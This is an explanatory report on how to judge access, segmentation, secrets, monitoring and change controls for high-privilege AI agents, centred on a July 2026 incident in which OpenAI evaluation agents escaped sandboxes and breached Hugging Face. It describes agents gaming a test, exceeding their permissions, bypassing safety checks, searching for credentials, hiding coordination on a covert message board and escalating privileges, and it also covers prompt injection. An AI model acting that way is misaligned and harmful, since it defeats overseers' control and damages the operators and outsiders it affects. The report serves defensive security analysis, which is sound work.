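# Access, segmentation, secrets, monitoring and change control for high-privilege AI systems: how to judge whether they are strong enough

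## What are these controls, and what does it mean to lose control of an AI component?

Organisations use access control, network segmentation, secrets management, runtime monitoring and change management to govern what people and programs can do to their computer systems. All five predate modern AI. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) whose current revision dates from 2020, gives their parts standard names such as "access enforcement", "event logging" and "configuration change control". Organisations now also have to apply these controls to AI systems that merge code, read passwords, alter cloud settings or run experiments on shared machines, sometimes with no human looking at the individual steps.

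### AI components and privilege

An AI component is the part of a larger system made up of a model, the software that runs it, its tools, its memory and its credentials. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) similarly describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The parts belong together because none of them does much harm alone. A language model produces text. The surrounding software reads some of that text as a command, say to delete a database, and sends the command on with a credential attached. The database carries out the command only because the credential is valid.

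A component is high-privilege when it can change, expose or destroy things that many other systems or people depend on. This has little to do with how capable the model is. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote in joint guidance on AI agents that the privileges an organisation assigns to agents "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce".

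Coding and deployment agents are the most familiar example. A release agent merges finished code changes into a company's main code base and deploys the result to production, the live systems that customers use. The agent may have few permissions of its own, but companies usually deploy through an automated pipeline that builds, tests and installs whatever is in the code base, and that pipeline tends to have far broader rights. Any code the agent merges will run with those rights. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes this as privilege amplification.

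An operations agent maintains running systems by restarting servers, resizing databases and installing patches. To do this, it needs rights on the control plane, the interfaces through which engineers create and change machines, networks, identities and permissions. Those rights can extend to the controls on the agent itself. For example, an agent that can edit firewall rules may be able to edit the ones that apply to it.

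The least obvious example of a high-privilege AI system is a model being trained or evaluated on a shared cluster, a pool of machines that several teams use to run jobs. The model has no role in production and perhaps no customers, but it may write and run its own code next to other teams' data, experiments and model files. The researchers may also be testing how well it can break into computers. An organisation that reviews security only at deployment will miss such a model.

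### How an operator loses control

An operator loses control of an AI component when it does something the operator both did not intend and cannot promptly stop. If the release agent proposes a disastrous change and the pipeline rejects it, the agent has misbehaved, but the operator is still in control.

An outsider can hijack the component, often by planting instructions in the data it reads. This is called prompt injection, and NIST traces it to an old weakness in computer security, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The release agent reads its operator's rules and a stranger's bug report as one run of text, so it can mistake a sentence in the report for an instruction to follow. An outsider who steals the agent's credentials may not need the model at all, because they can call the same services under the agent's name. Someone may also have tampered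 with the model before it was deployed, by poisoning its training data or planting a backdoor.

In one scenario from the agencies' guidance, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool used by a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The attacker inherits the agent's privileges, then modifies contracts and approves payments. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a trusted program uses its authority for someone who lacks it. The records look legitimate because every action carries the trusted agent's name.

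An AI agent can malfunction without any outsider being involved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its agents, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes some of the entries. One user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else. Another user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a code base. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

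The component can also knowingly exceed its limits to reach a goal. "Knowingly" here means that the component's instructions state the limit, or another system has just refused a request, and the component then acts to get around the limit or refusal. The word need not imply an inner life. The goal may be the one the operator assigned. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they force reboots. Anthropic's log contains milder, real cases. After a deploy command failed a safety check, one agent reran it with an option that skips the check. Another agent met an authentication error and searched configuration files for other credentials instead of asking.

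Anthropic would probably count most of this as "overeager" behaviour. It reserves "misaligned" for a model that pursues a goal of its own, which it said it was not then seeing in practice. It made that statement when it launched the feature, before agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. For judging controls, it doesn't matter much whose goal the model is pursuing. A program that looks for another way in after a refusal is much harder to contain than one that stops, whatever its goal.

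### Why the same controls face all of this

Hijacking, malfunction and goal-seeking all end with a request to another system, usually with a valid credential. A delete command sent to a database looks the same whether an attacker is directing the component, the component has confused two names, or it has found that deletion is the quickest way to finish its task. So Anthropic treats blocking the action as the defence whatever the cause, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends least privilege, the rule that an agent should hold only the rights its current task needs, as protection against "compromised or misbehaving agents". The older catalogue likewise covers structural failures and human errors as well as hostile attacks, according to *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*, a summary by ND-ISAC, an information-sharing body for the US defence industry.

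The pressure on the controls depends on the cause. A malfunctioning component hits a gap by accident. A hijacker searches for gaps, but from outside or through a component he may only partly steer. A component that knowingly exceeds its limits searches from inside, whereas much ordinary isolation assumes that the program inside the boundary, such as a web server, will not look for a way out. Security teams have long isolated hostile code to study it, but they did not also give it work to do, credentials and permission to deploy.

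Some design choices make sense only without that assumption. In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model reviews risky commands before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to a human. The six agencies likewise want agents to run in enclaves without write access to the logs.

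In January 2026, NIST asked the public whether this calls for new controls or better versions of the old ones. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that the most common answer was to extend the existing frameworks. Amazon and Microsoft were among those who gave this answer, and both have reason to dislike a separate regime because they sell AI agents. But the agreement goes well beyond vendors. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports a widespread view that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but will need adaptation, and the six agencies also treat agent security as part of ordinary security practice.

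### The five controls

A control can prevent harm by stopping an action before it happens, detect harm by alerting someone who can respond, or limit the damage from an action that nothing stopped. Suppose the release agent tries to merge a faulty change. A rule that an engineer must approve every merge may prevent the deployment. If the change gets through, an alarm on rising error rates detects it, and a pipeline that first installs new code on one server in a hundred limits the damage. Most controls do all three to some extent, but usually do one more than the others.

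NIST's glossary defines *access control* as the process of granting or denying specific requests to obtain and use information and related services. The release agent first presents an identity, the name under which other systems know it. Authentication checks that the identity is really the agent's, typically with a key or token. Authorisation then determines what that identity may do. It might allow the agent to deploy the web shop but not to change the payroll system. Access control mainly prevents unauthorised actions, and its great weakness is that it cannot assess the purpose of a request that its rules permit. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a patching agent with write access across the file system is asked to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. It does both because its permissions allow both, even though the request came from someone outside the privileged IT group.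 *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that role-based permissions are insufficient for agents, whose actions depend partly on untrusted input, and that the check has to take the current task into account.

Network segmentation divides a network into zones and lets only approved traffic pass between them. Segmentation also includes isolating individual programs. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the core of the operating system with other programs. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, which generally provides stronger isolation. A proxy is an intermediary that forwards only the traffic its rules allow, and engineers often use one to filter egress, the traffic that leaves a protected environment. Segmentation mainly limits harm by restricting how far a component can reach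 once control of it is lost, but it cannot stop harm that travels along a permitted path. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that sandboxes, closed environments for running code, provide a high level of containment even when the model's reasoning is compromised. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes sandboxes as a backstop for when monitoring fails, but warns that weak or misconfigured ones cannot fill that role.

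Secrets management protects the passwords, keys and tokens that grant access to systems. It covers the whole life of a secret. For cryptographic keys, for example, NIST has organisations set requirements for generation, distribution, storage, access and destruction. A well-run program fetches a secret from a guarded store when it needs one, keeps no copy in its code, and receives a secret that soon expires. This prevents some leaks and makes others less useful to an attacker. Anthropic's log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal compute cluster. If such a token lasts a year, somebody could find and use it at any time that year, whereas one that expires after ten minutes leaves little time for misuse. Secrets management cannot stop a component from misusing a valid credential that it is entitled to hold.

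Runtime monitoring software checks a component while it works. It compares live actions and logs, which are time-stamped records of what a system did, with rules or with normal behaviour, and raises an alarm or pauses the component if they don't fit. Monitoring mainly detects problems, but it can also prevent them when the component has to wait for a verdict before it acts, as in auto mode. The six agencies warn that agents can outpace human monitoring and that their tools may act outside the monitor's view. Monitors also make mistakes. The auto-mode classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of the harmless commands in a sample of 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, but it let through 17 per cent of 52 real overeager actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reported that Anthropic was making this mode the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August,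 so many people now rely on a monitor of this type.

Change management governs who may alter code, settings and permissions, who must approve the changes, which tests come first and how to restore the previous state. It applies both to changes the release agent makes and to changes made to the agent, such as a new model, another tool or wider rights. The six agencies would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. Review prevents harm, and rollback limits it but cannot retrieve data that has already left the system. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also recommends this pairing for single actions, with checks before execution and validation afterwards. Review depends on the reviewer's attention. Users of Claude Code accept 93 per cent of its permission prompts, and Anthropic worries that people stop reading them.

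### Strong enough for what, and against whom

Whether a control is strong enough depends on the harm it is meant to prevent and the threat it faces, which may be a simple mistake, an attacker or a persistent model. Anthropic's 17 per cent figure shows why the harm matters. The company calls its classifier a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but says it is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

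How well the classifier works depends just as much on how the component behaves. Against a single blunder, it fails about 17 per cent of the time, although the sample is small and nine misses in 52 would fit a true rate anywhere between roughly 9 and 30 per cent. If a component makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43 per cent. The attempts probably aren't independent, however. The chance would be lower for a component that repeats itself and higher for one that learns from each refusal.

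Even against the same opponent, whether a control is strong enough depends on the possible harm. If the release agent can break only an internal wiki, a rollback within the hour may be enough. If it can read customer records, a rollback can't undo an outsider's having already copied them, so another control has to prevent the copying. An auditor's rating of "change management: adequate" can't be checked unless the auditor names the harm and the opponent.

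Strict rules block harmless work too, so making every control as strict as possible is not the answer. The six agencies instead advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the release agent. A company that runs one anyway has to estimate what the agent could destroy before it can decide how strong its controls need to be.

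## How did the controls fail in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, worked as agents in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. Hundreds of these agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, looking for a way to cheat on the test. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models. All five controls failed at some point, at one company or the other, though most also worked at some point.

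Almost everything known about what happened inside OpenAI comes from the company's own *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs and published its own timeline, so there are two accounts of the break-in.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards in its commercial products, to see what the models could do at full strength. The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI found that these tasks, 22 per cent of the set, made up 93 per cent of those that agents later discussed with each other. So the pressure on the sandbox came mostly from agents that could not complete their tasks. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent.

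### A package store that many workloads shared

OpenAI gave each run its own container, but the agents still needed to install software packages. OpenAI ran an internal package store, JFrog's Artifactory, to fetch packages for the containers instead of letting them contact public package sites. The store therefore needed access to the internet, and the containers needed access to the store. Security engineers call such a system a shared service because otherwise separate workloads can use it. OpenAI also gave many of the workloads the same credential for the store.

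Agents were leaving files in the store by 20 April. On 12 May an agent in a training run lacked a file that its task required, and it left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and began writing their own, and the store became a message board. According to OpenAI, they needed no vulnerability for this, because the shared credential already let them write to the store. The company's list of events calls it a "reader" credential, so anyone who judged it by its name would have missed the write access.

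Segmentation failed on 26 May, when agents exploited a weakness in the store to make it fetch internet content for them. The rule against direct internet access did not stop them because the connection came from the store. On the same day, other agents got out through a proxy that let some research workloads browse the web under central rules. These agents used Hugging Face tokens that their owners had exposed publicly to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, but the relay shows that a proxy provided for looking things up could also carry data out.

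An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access at around that time, but the store stayed in use. On 11 June OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model that could read what earlier models had left in the store, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reports on a talk the company gave at the Black Hat security conference.

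### Administrator rights, an alert and a rebuild

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unknown flaw in the store to give the shared credential administrator rights. They had these rights at 20:15 UTC and had created two administrator accounts by 20:37. Over the following days they also installed extensions that let them run their own commands inside the store. If a change process had covered the store, someone would have checked who requested the two accounts. According to OpenAI, its responders found evidence of such changes only on 5 July, nine days later.

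A security tool had raised an alert much sooner, on 27 June, after detecting a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a stepping stone to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons. Perhaps a port sweep looked normal in a test of hacking ability. If so, this environment would be hard to monitor, because the forbidden behaviour resembles the assigned work. Still, the responders knew that the agents were using the store for something other than packages. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

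This stage ended because the agents' traffic overloaded the store, which went down late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders recognised an administrator-level takeover, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running by 01:16 on 6 July. New workloads no longer received the shared credential, and OpenAI had blocked the flawed route to administrator rights and restricted what agents could request. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the same day.

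These were sensible repairs to the fault that the responders had found. But the leaders in charge of detection and response still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although responders had found it on 27 June. When cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, the rebuilt store was still a shared service with a route to the internet, and agents with impossible tasks still had reason to look for that route.

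### The new route out

Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July. An attempt succeeded at 00:06 on 8 July, just under 47 hours after the store came back online. Agents had a working message board again by 16:01 that day.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, all meant to be isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 joined the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

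OpenAI's network controls were strong on the direct path to the internet but much weaker on the path through the store. On 9 July, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet from there. The outbound controls blocked the connection, and the agent then got out through the store. OpenAI has since removed the store from this environment and added separate layers of network isolation.

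The rebuild had not settled who could use the store either. OpenAI reports that on 9 July agents anonymously obtained access tokens from it that were valid for a year. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), JFrog's release notes describe several vulnerabilities that could be combined into a critical attack if the operator has enabled anonymous access. That setting is off by default, and JFrog recommends against it in production. OpenAI's account suggests that it was on. JFrog has an interest in pointing to its customer's settings, since the vulnerabilities were in its own product. Even so, it is hard to see why a package store for hacking tests should give unidentified callers access for a year.

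Outside OpenAI, the agents found many credentials that strangers had left in public. During the attack they used one account on each of four other services, one as a relay, one for storage and two only to read from. On 10 July an agent found 14 valid Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the message board.

### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face lets people upload datasets, which its servers then process and display. The agents entered through this service by uploading datasets that exploited faults in the processing software. As at OpenAI, they used a path that the company had deliberately left open. By then they were operating from an application that somebody else had left exposed to the internet at a cloud provider. The machine had no direct network path into Hugging Face's cluster, according to the summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier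 Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

OpenAI gives the following times. At 04:38 on 11 July a worker, one of the programs that process datasets, returned its own configuration to an agent. The credentials in that configuration were on the message board 26 minutes later. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on a worker, and the agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

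Access control should have confined the damage to those workers. Hugging Face runs them on Kubernetes, software that manages the containers on a cluster. Shortly before midnight, an agent used a worker's account to read the secret of a connector, part of the tool Hugging Face uses to manage access to its clusters. Displaying a dataset doesn't seem to require that secret. The secret alone let the agent list about 54 destinations. Early on 12 July, agents were creating privileged workloads in other connected clusters, so they could now change Hugging Face's infrastructure as well as view it. They had gone from a single worker to administrator access on several clusters in under 13 hours, reaching the connector secret after about eight.

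Another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, gained much less access with a narrower credential. It had taken over a different worker and used it to obtain the temporary credentials of the underlying machine. These let it read details of that machine and of its own container group. Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

Secrets management was also weak. On 12 July the agents copied three secret objects, which Kubernetes uses to store credentials for programs. OpenAI says that round of harvesting gave them production database credentials, several kinds of messaging token, a private key for the code repositories, a cloud account key and dozens of keys for outside services. They had already extracted a key to the company's private network at 20:18 on 11 July. It still worked almost 27 hours later, at 22:59 on 12 July, when they used it to connect an outside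 machine to that network. The agents then got past the network protection around Hugging Face's source code and downloaded private repositories.

On 13 July they changed one private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main code. The automated pipeline ran their code immediately, before any merge. The change never reached a release or production, but OpenAI does not say who closed the pull request, so it is not clear that Hugging Face's review process stopped it. The release agent also works through pull requests, and requiring an engineer to approve every merge offers no protection against code that the pipeline runs beforehand.

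Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security signals, and that a combination of several signals revealed the agents. The disclosure was published on Thursday 16 July and dates the detection only to "earlier this week". The agents had reached several clusters by early Sunday, so detection very probably came too late to prevent that. Hugging Face listed among its first repairs an alerting system that pages a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that it had lost time over the weekend.

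Hugging Face reconstructed some 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 of them on 11 July alone, an average of more than five a minute. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked requests to help analyse the logs because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

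The damage to customers was small for such a deep intrusion. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published packages and container images were clean. According to the later timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to relate to the test. It is uncertain how much the controls limited the damage, because the agents had administrator access and may have left other customer content alone only because it would not have helped them pass the test.

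Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner*, a security vendor's analysis, argues that no single step in the attack would have looked unusual in a security test from 2015. That fits the spread through Hugging Face fairly well but OpenAI's side less well, since the agents there found several previously unknown flaws in the store. Hugging Face itself concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*).

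### The events of 19 and 20 July

On 13 July, as the intrusion at Hugging Face was ending, agents took over OpenAI's package store a second time. They stole its signing key, which the store uses to mark credentials as genuine. Whoever holds that key can produce an administrator credential that the store will accept. (SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026), reporting on the Black Hat talk, traced the Hugging Face attack to this second takeover, but OpenAI's later report dates the takeover to after most of the attack.)

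OpenAI lists no alert in the six days that followed. On 19 July, agents running a different model found the key material and code for using it in a part of the store that anyone could read without logging in. They created a new administrator credential for themselves. Deleting the earlier agents' accounts would not have prevented this while the store still accepted the stolen key.

An alert about unusual identity-related requests came at 12:03 that day, but responders didn't begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Much of the worst damage inside OpenAI happened during that time. By 14:43 agents had stolen further tokens and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets service, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines, and they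 then gained administrator rights over the cluster. Willison reports that OpenAI's speakers at Black Hat partly attributed this to service accounts with more permissions than they needed.

The agents also used the stolen credentials to create public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. This may have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal systems. The sandbox initially had no direct internet access, but the agents that had left it could now use the control plane to open the network to traffic from the internet. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

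Most of the containment took place on 20 July. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories in the store that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and initially denied the research workloads all outbound network access. It later removed the store from the research workloads' environment. OpenAI shut down the workloads of the research model's family by 23 July, then found one more version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

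OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July because its responders had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion.

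### How much outsiders have checked

METR and Redwood's review did not examine most of the story about OpenAI's controls. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. They relied on data from OpenAI that lacked a small fraction of the agents' activity. OpenAI's account is therefore the only source for the decision to let the run continue on 27 June and the slow response on 19 July, though the company had little reason to invent facts that embarrass it. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings.

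The evidence about the break-in at Hugging Face is stronger, because the company investigated it before it knew who was responsible. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a later investigation by outside researchers using public traces, reports that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face.

The entries below come from OpenAI's report, except those on Hugging Face's network path, its detection of the intrusion and its check of published software, which come from Hugging Face.

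| Control | In place | What failed | What still held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | **OpenAI:** a "reader" credential for the package store. **Hugging Face:** accounts with set permissions for each worker | **OpenAI:** many workloads shared the credential, and agents turned it into administrator rights. **Hugging Face:** a worker's account could read the connector secret | **OpenAI:** the rebuilt store denied administrator rights on 9 July, but fell on 13 July. **Hugging Face:** its systems denied one agent's requests for wider listings and secrets |
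| Network segmentation | **OpenAI:** no direct internet access from the sandboxes. **Hugging Face:** no direct path from the agents' outside machine to the cluster | **OpenAI:** the store carried traffic out. **Hugging Face:** uploaded datasets ran code inside, and a stolen key opened the private network | **OpenAI:** outbound controls refused a direct connection on 9 July |
| Secrets management | **OpenAI:** a cloud secrets service. **Hugging Face:** secrets stored in Kubernetes | **OpenAI:** tokens lasted a year, the stolen signing key still worked after six days, and agents read 956 secrets. **Hugging Face:** a stolen network key worked for almost 27 hours | **Hugging Face:** it had replaced two stolen credentials before OpenAI called |
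| Runtime monitoring | **OpenAI:** automated alerts and on-call staff. **Hugging Face:** AI-assisted sorting of security signals | **OpenAI:** staff let the run continue on 27 June and took over five hours to begin stopping runs on 19 July. **Hugging Face:** detection probably came after agents had reached several clusters | **OpenAI:** alerts fired on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. **Hugging Face:** it found the intrusion without outside help |
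| Change management | **OpenAI:** a rebuild and new restrictions before evaluations resumed. **Hugging Face:** pull requests for code changes | **OpenAI:** agents added administrators, extensions and public load balancers, and evaluations resumed with a usable way out. **Hugging Face:** the pipeline ran code from a draft | **Hugging Face:** the draft never merged, and published packages and images were clean |

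## How much harm could one lost component do?

The agents in OpenAI's test started with a credential for a package store, and some ended up with administrator rights over a cluster. To judge how bad a loss of control could be, an operator has to work out the component's effective reach, which is everything it can read, change or stop, including through other systems and credentials it gains access to.

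In a smaller accident in 2026, which involved no hacking, a coding agent deleted live data at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. Founder Jer Crane says in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* that the agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production database and its latest backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. The agent used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave authority over Railway's whole programming interface. Crane says he didn't know the token had such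 broad authority.

This agent's intended use, a routine task in staging, did not limit the harm it could do, because Railway's interface checked the token and not the reason for the request. A rating based on intended use would have put the possible harm near zero. A hijacker can use a component for his own purpose, and a component that malfunctions or pursues a goal past its limits is already acting outside its intended use. The rating therefore has to assume that the component will misuse every right it can get. Intended use still helps estimate likelihood, since a component that deploys code all day will probably break deployments more often than it breaks anything else.

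### Drawing the access graph

The assessment starts with a list of the component's direct rights: the identities it can act under, the credentials it can read, the tools it can call and the machines on which it can run code. The list should be based on the permissions in force, because a credential's name can be misleading. OpenAI's "reader" credential could write, and PocketOS's domain token could delete databases. The list should also include every file the component can open, because some files contain tokens that nobody meant it to have.

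The next step is to draw a graph whose nodes are systems and credentials. An arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A gains access to B, and its label shows whether they can read, change or delete B. The effective reach starts as the set of direct rights. Each round adds every node that an arrow from the set leads to, until a round adds nothing new. Some arrows have two conditions. For example, a database may require both a valid password and a connection from a particular network, so it joins the set only once the component has both. These arrows need rechecking after each round because a newly added node may supply the missing condition.

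People tend to forget the arrows on the graph that don't look like permissions. If a machine runs whatever the component writes, the component can use that machine's rights. A shared service can connect workloads that the network otherwise keeps apart. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six agencies, points out that if one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the trusted agent can affect both. An engineer who approves everything an agent proposes belongs on the graph for the same reason.

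Software flaws that nobody has found yet are harder to account for. OpenAI's agents found several in the package store, so a graph that left such flaws out would understate the possible harm. But an arrow for every imaginable flaw would connect everything to everything. One workable compromise is to draw a dashed arrow wherever the component can send requests to a system with greater rights than its own, and to rate the harm both with and without the dashed arrows. If the two ratings are far apart, the operator is relying on one piece of software to have no serious flaws.

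Even a complete graph only describes access on the day someone drew it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three methods of safety analysis to AI and finds that a control structure can degrade through ordinary use without any component failing. One cause it lists is the discontinuity when an operator swaps one model for another, which could leave every arrow in the graph unchanged.

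With the reach established, the operator picks out the worst outcomes and rates each on four points:

- **Size:** how much data, money or service the company would lose.
- **Reversibility:** whether the company could restore the earlier state, from what, and how long that would take.
- **Speed:** how long the harm takes to complete, compared with how long staff need to notice and stop it. Nine seconds leaves no time for anyone to step in.
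- **Effect on outsiders:** what happens to people and organisations that had no say in the component's rights. At PocketOS these were the rental companies and the people who had booked cars.

It is easy to overestimate how reversible a harm is. Even after the PocketOS incident, reports differed on how much data could be recovered. Information Age reported that the latest recoverable backup was three months old, Financial Express reported that Crane later confirmed the data had been recovered, and Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* said that the company could not fully recover the past few months. PocketOS could not restore the data from its own backups and had to ask Railway for help. A rating made in advance should treat harm that a company cannot undo by itself as irreversible.

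### Working through the release agent

Suppose the release agent works for an online shop, which lists it in its software inventory as "deploys code". It has direct rights to merge code, start deployments and read one database credential. The agent needs the credential because new code sometimes changes the layout of the database's tables, so the credential also permits deleting tables.

Anything the agent merges will run on the pipeline's build machine. That machine has a cloud role, which is a set of permissions attached to a machine instead of a person. The role can change network rules, because some deployments need new connections. It can also delete backups, because an engineer once gave the machine the job of clearing out old ones. A review of the agent's own account would show neither permission, because both belong to the machine's role.

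| Starting point | What it gives access to | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Release agent | Code base, deployments, database credential | Direct rights |
| Code base | Build machine | The machine runs whatever the agent merges |
| Build machine | Cloud role | The cloud provider attaches the role to the machine |
| Cloud role | Network rules, backups | The role may change the rules and delete the backups |
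| Deployments | Production servers | Deployed code runs there |
| Database credential and production servers | Production database | The database requires a valid credential and a connection from the production network |

The database accepts connections only from the production network, but the agent can reach it because the code the agent deploys runs on that network. If the code ran elsewhere, the agent could use the cloud role to change the rule. So a component described only as deploying code can destroy the database and its backups.

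Rating each access right separately would miss the harm that several can do together, so the operator has to rate combinations, especially any that include both an asset and the means of recovering it. For example, if the agent deletes only the database, the company loses some hours of trading while it restores a backup. If the agent deletes only the backups, no customer notices. If it deletes both, the company permanently loses its orders and accounts.

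The agent could also copy the customer records and change the network rules so that the copies can leave the company's network. This harm is irreversible too, and it falls mainly on outsiders, who may face fraud for years. Faulty code is less serious because the company can usually roll it back within the hour, although a rollback does not refund customers the shop has wrongly charged. On this evidence, the release agent's potential harm is rated as large, partly irreversible, faster than humans can respond, and serious for outsiders.

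### Three published ways to rate consequences

Several organisations had rating methods before companies began to deploy agents like this one. US federal agencies use NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199. It covers three kinds of loss: confidentiality (someone discloses information without permission), integrity (someone alters or destroys it) and availability (people cannot access it). For each kind, the agency rates the potential impact on its operations, its assets or individuals as low if the effect would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. A high-impact loss could, for example, leave the agency unable to perform one of its primary functions, or cause someone's death.

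A system takes the highest rating of any information on it, a rule that NIST calls the high water mark. One of the standard's examples is a control system that distributes power to a military installation. Its sensor data rate high for integrity and availability and its administrative records rate low throughout, so the system rates high for integrity and availability. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the highest of the three ratings then becomes the system's single level, as *Selecting security control baselines* explains. *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (Radack, 2004) describes the rating as the starting point for choosing controls.

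The weakness for AI components comes from a footnote in which NIST recognised that running programs could need their own rating but left them out "in the interest of simplification", assuming that the information on a system already indicates the worst case. That assumption fails for the release agent, because its system holds source code, logs and one credential, while the backups the agent can delete are somewhere else. The standard does require password files to have protection that matches the most sensitive user information on the same system, but the build machine's cloud role isn't on the agent's system. An assessor could therefore follow the rules and rate the agent moderate. The standard leaves some room for judgement, and in the power example the managers raise the confidentiality rating partly because of the system's processing functions, but the standard has no separate measure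 of speed or reversibility.

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that works on energy and infrastructure, has a method called consequence-driven engineering. It starts with the events an organisation could not bear and works back to how someone could cause them. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells the team to assume that an adversary understands the equipment and already has access, including all credentials, because a skilled and determined adversary "can and will" penetrate the network it targets (Idaho National Laboratory, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering*, 2021). Assuming existing access is close to right for an AI component, because the operator gives it some from the start.

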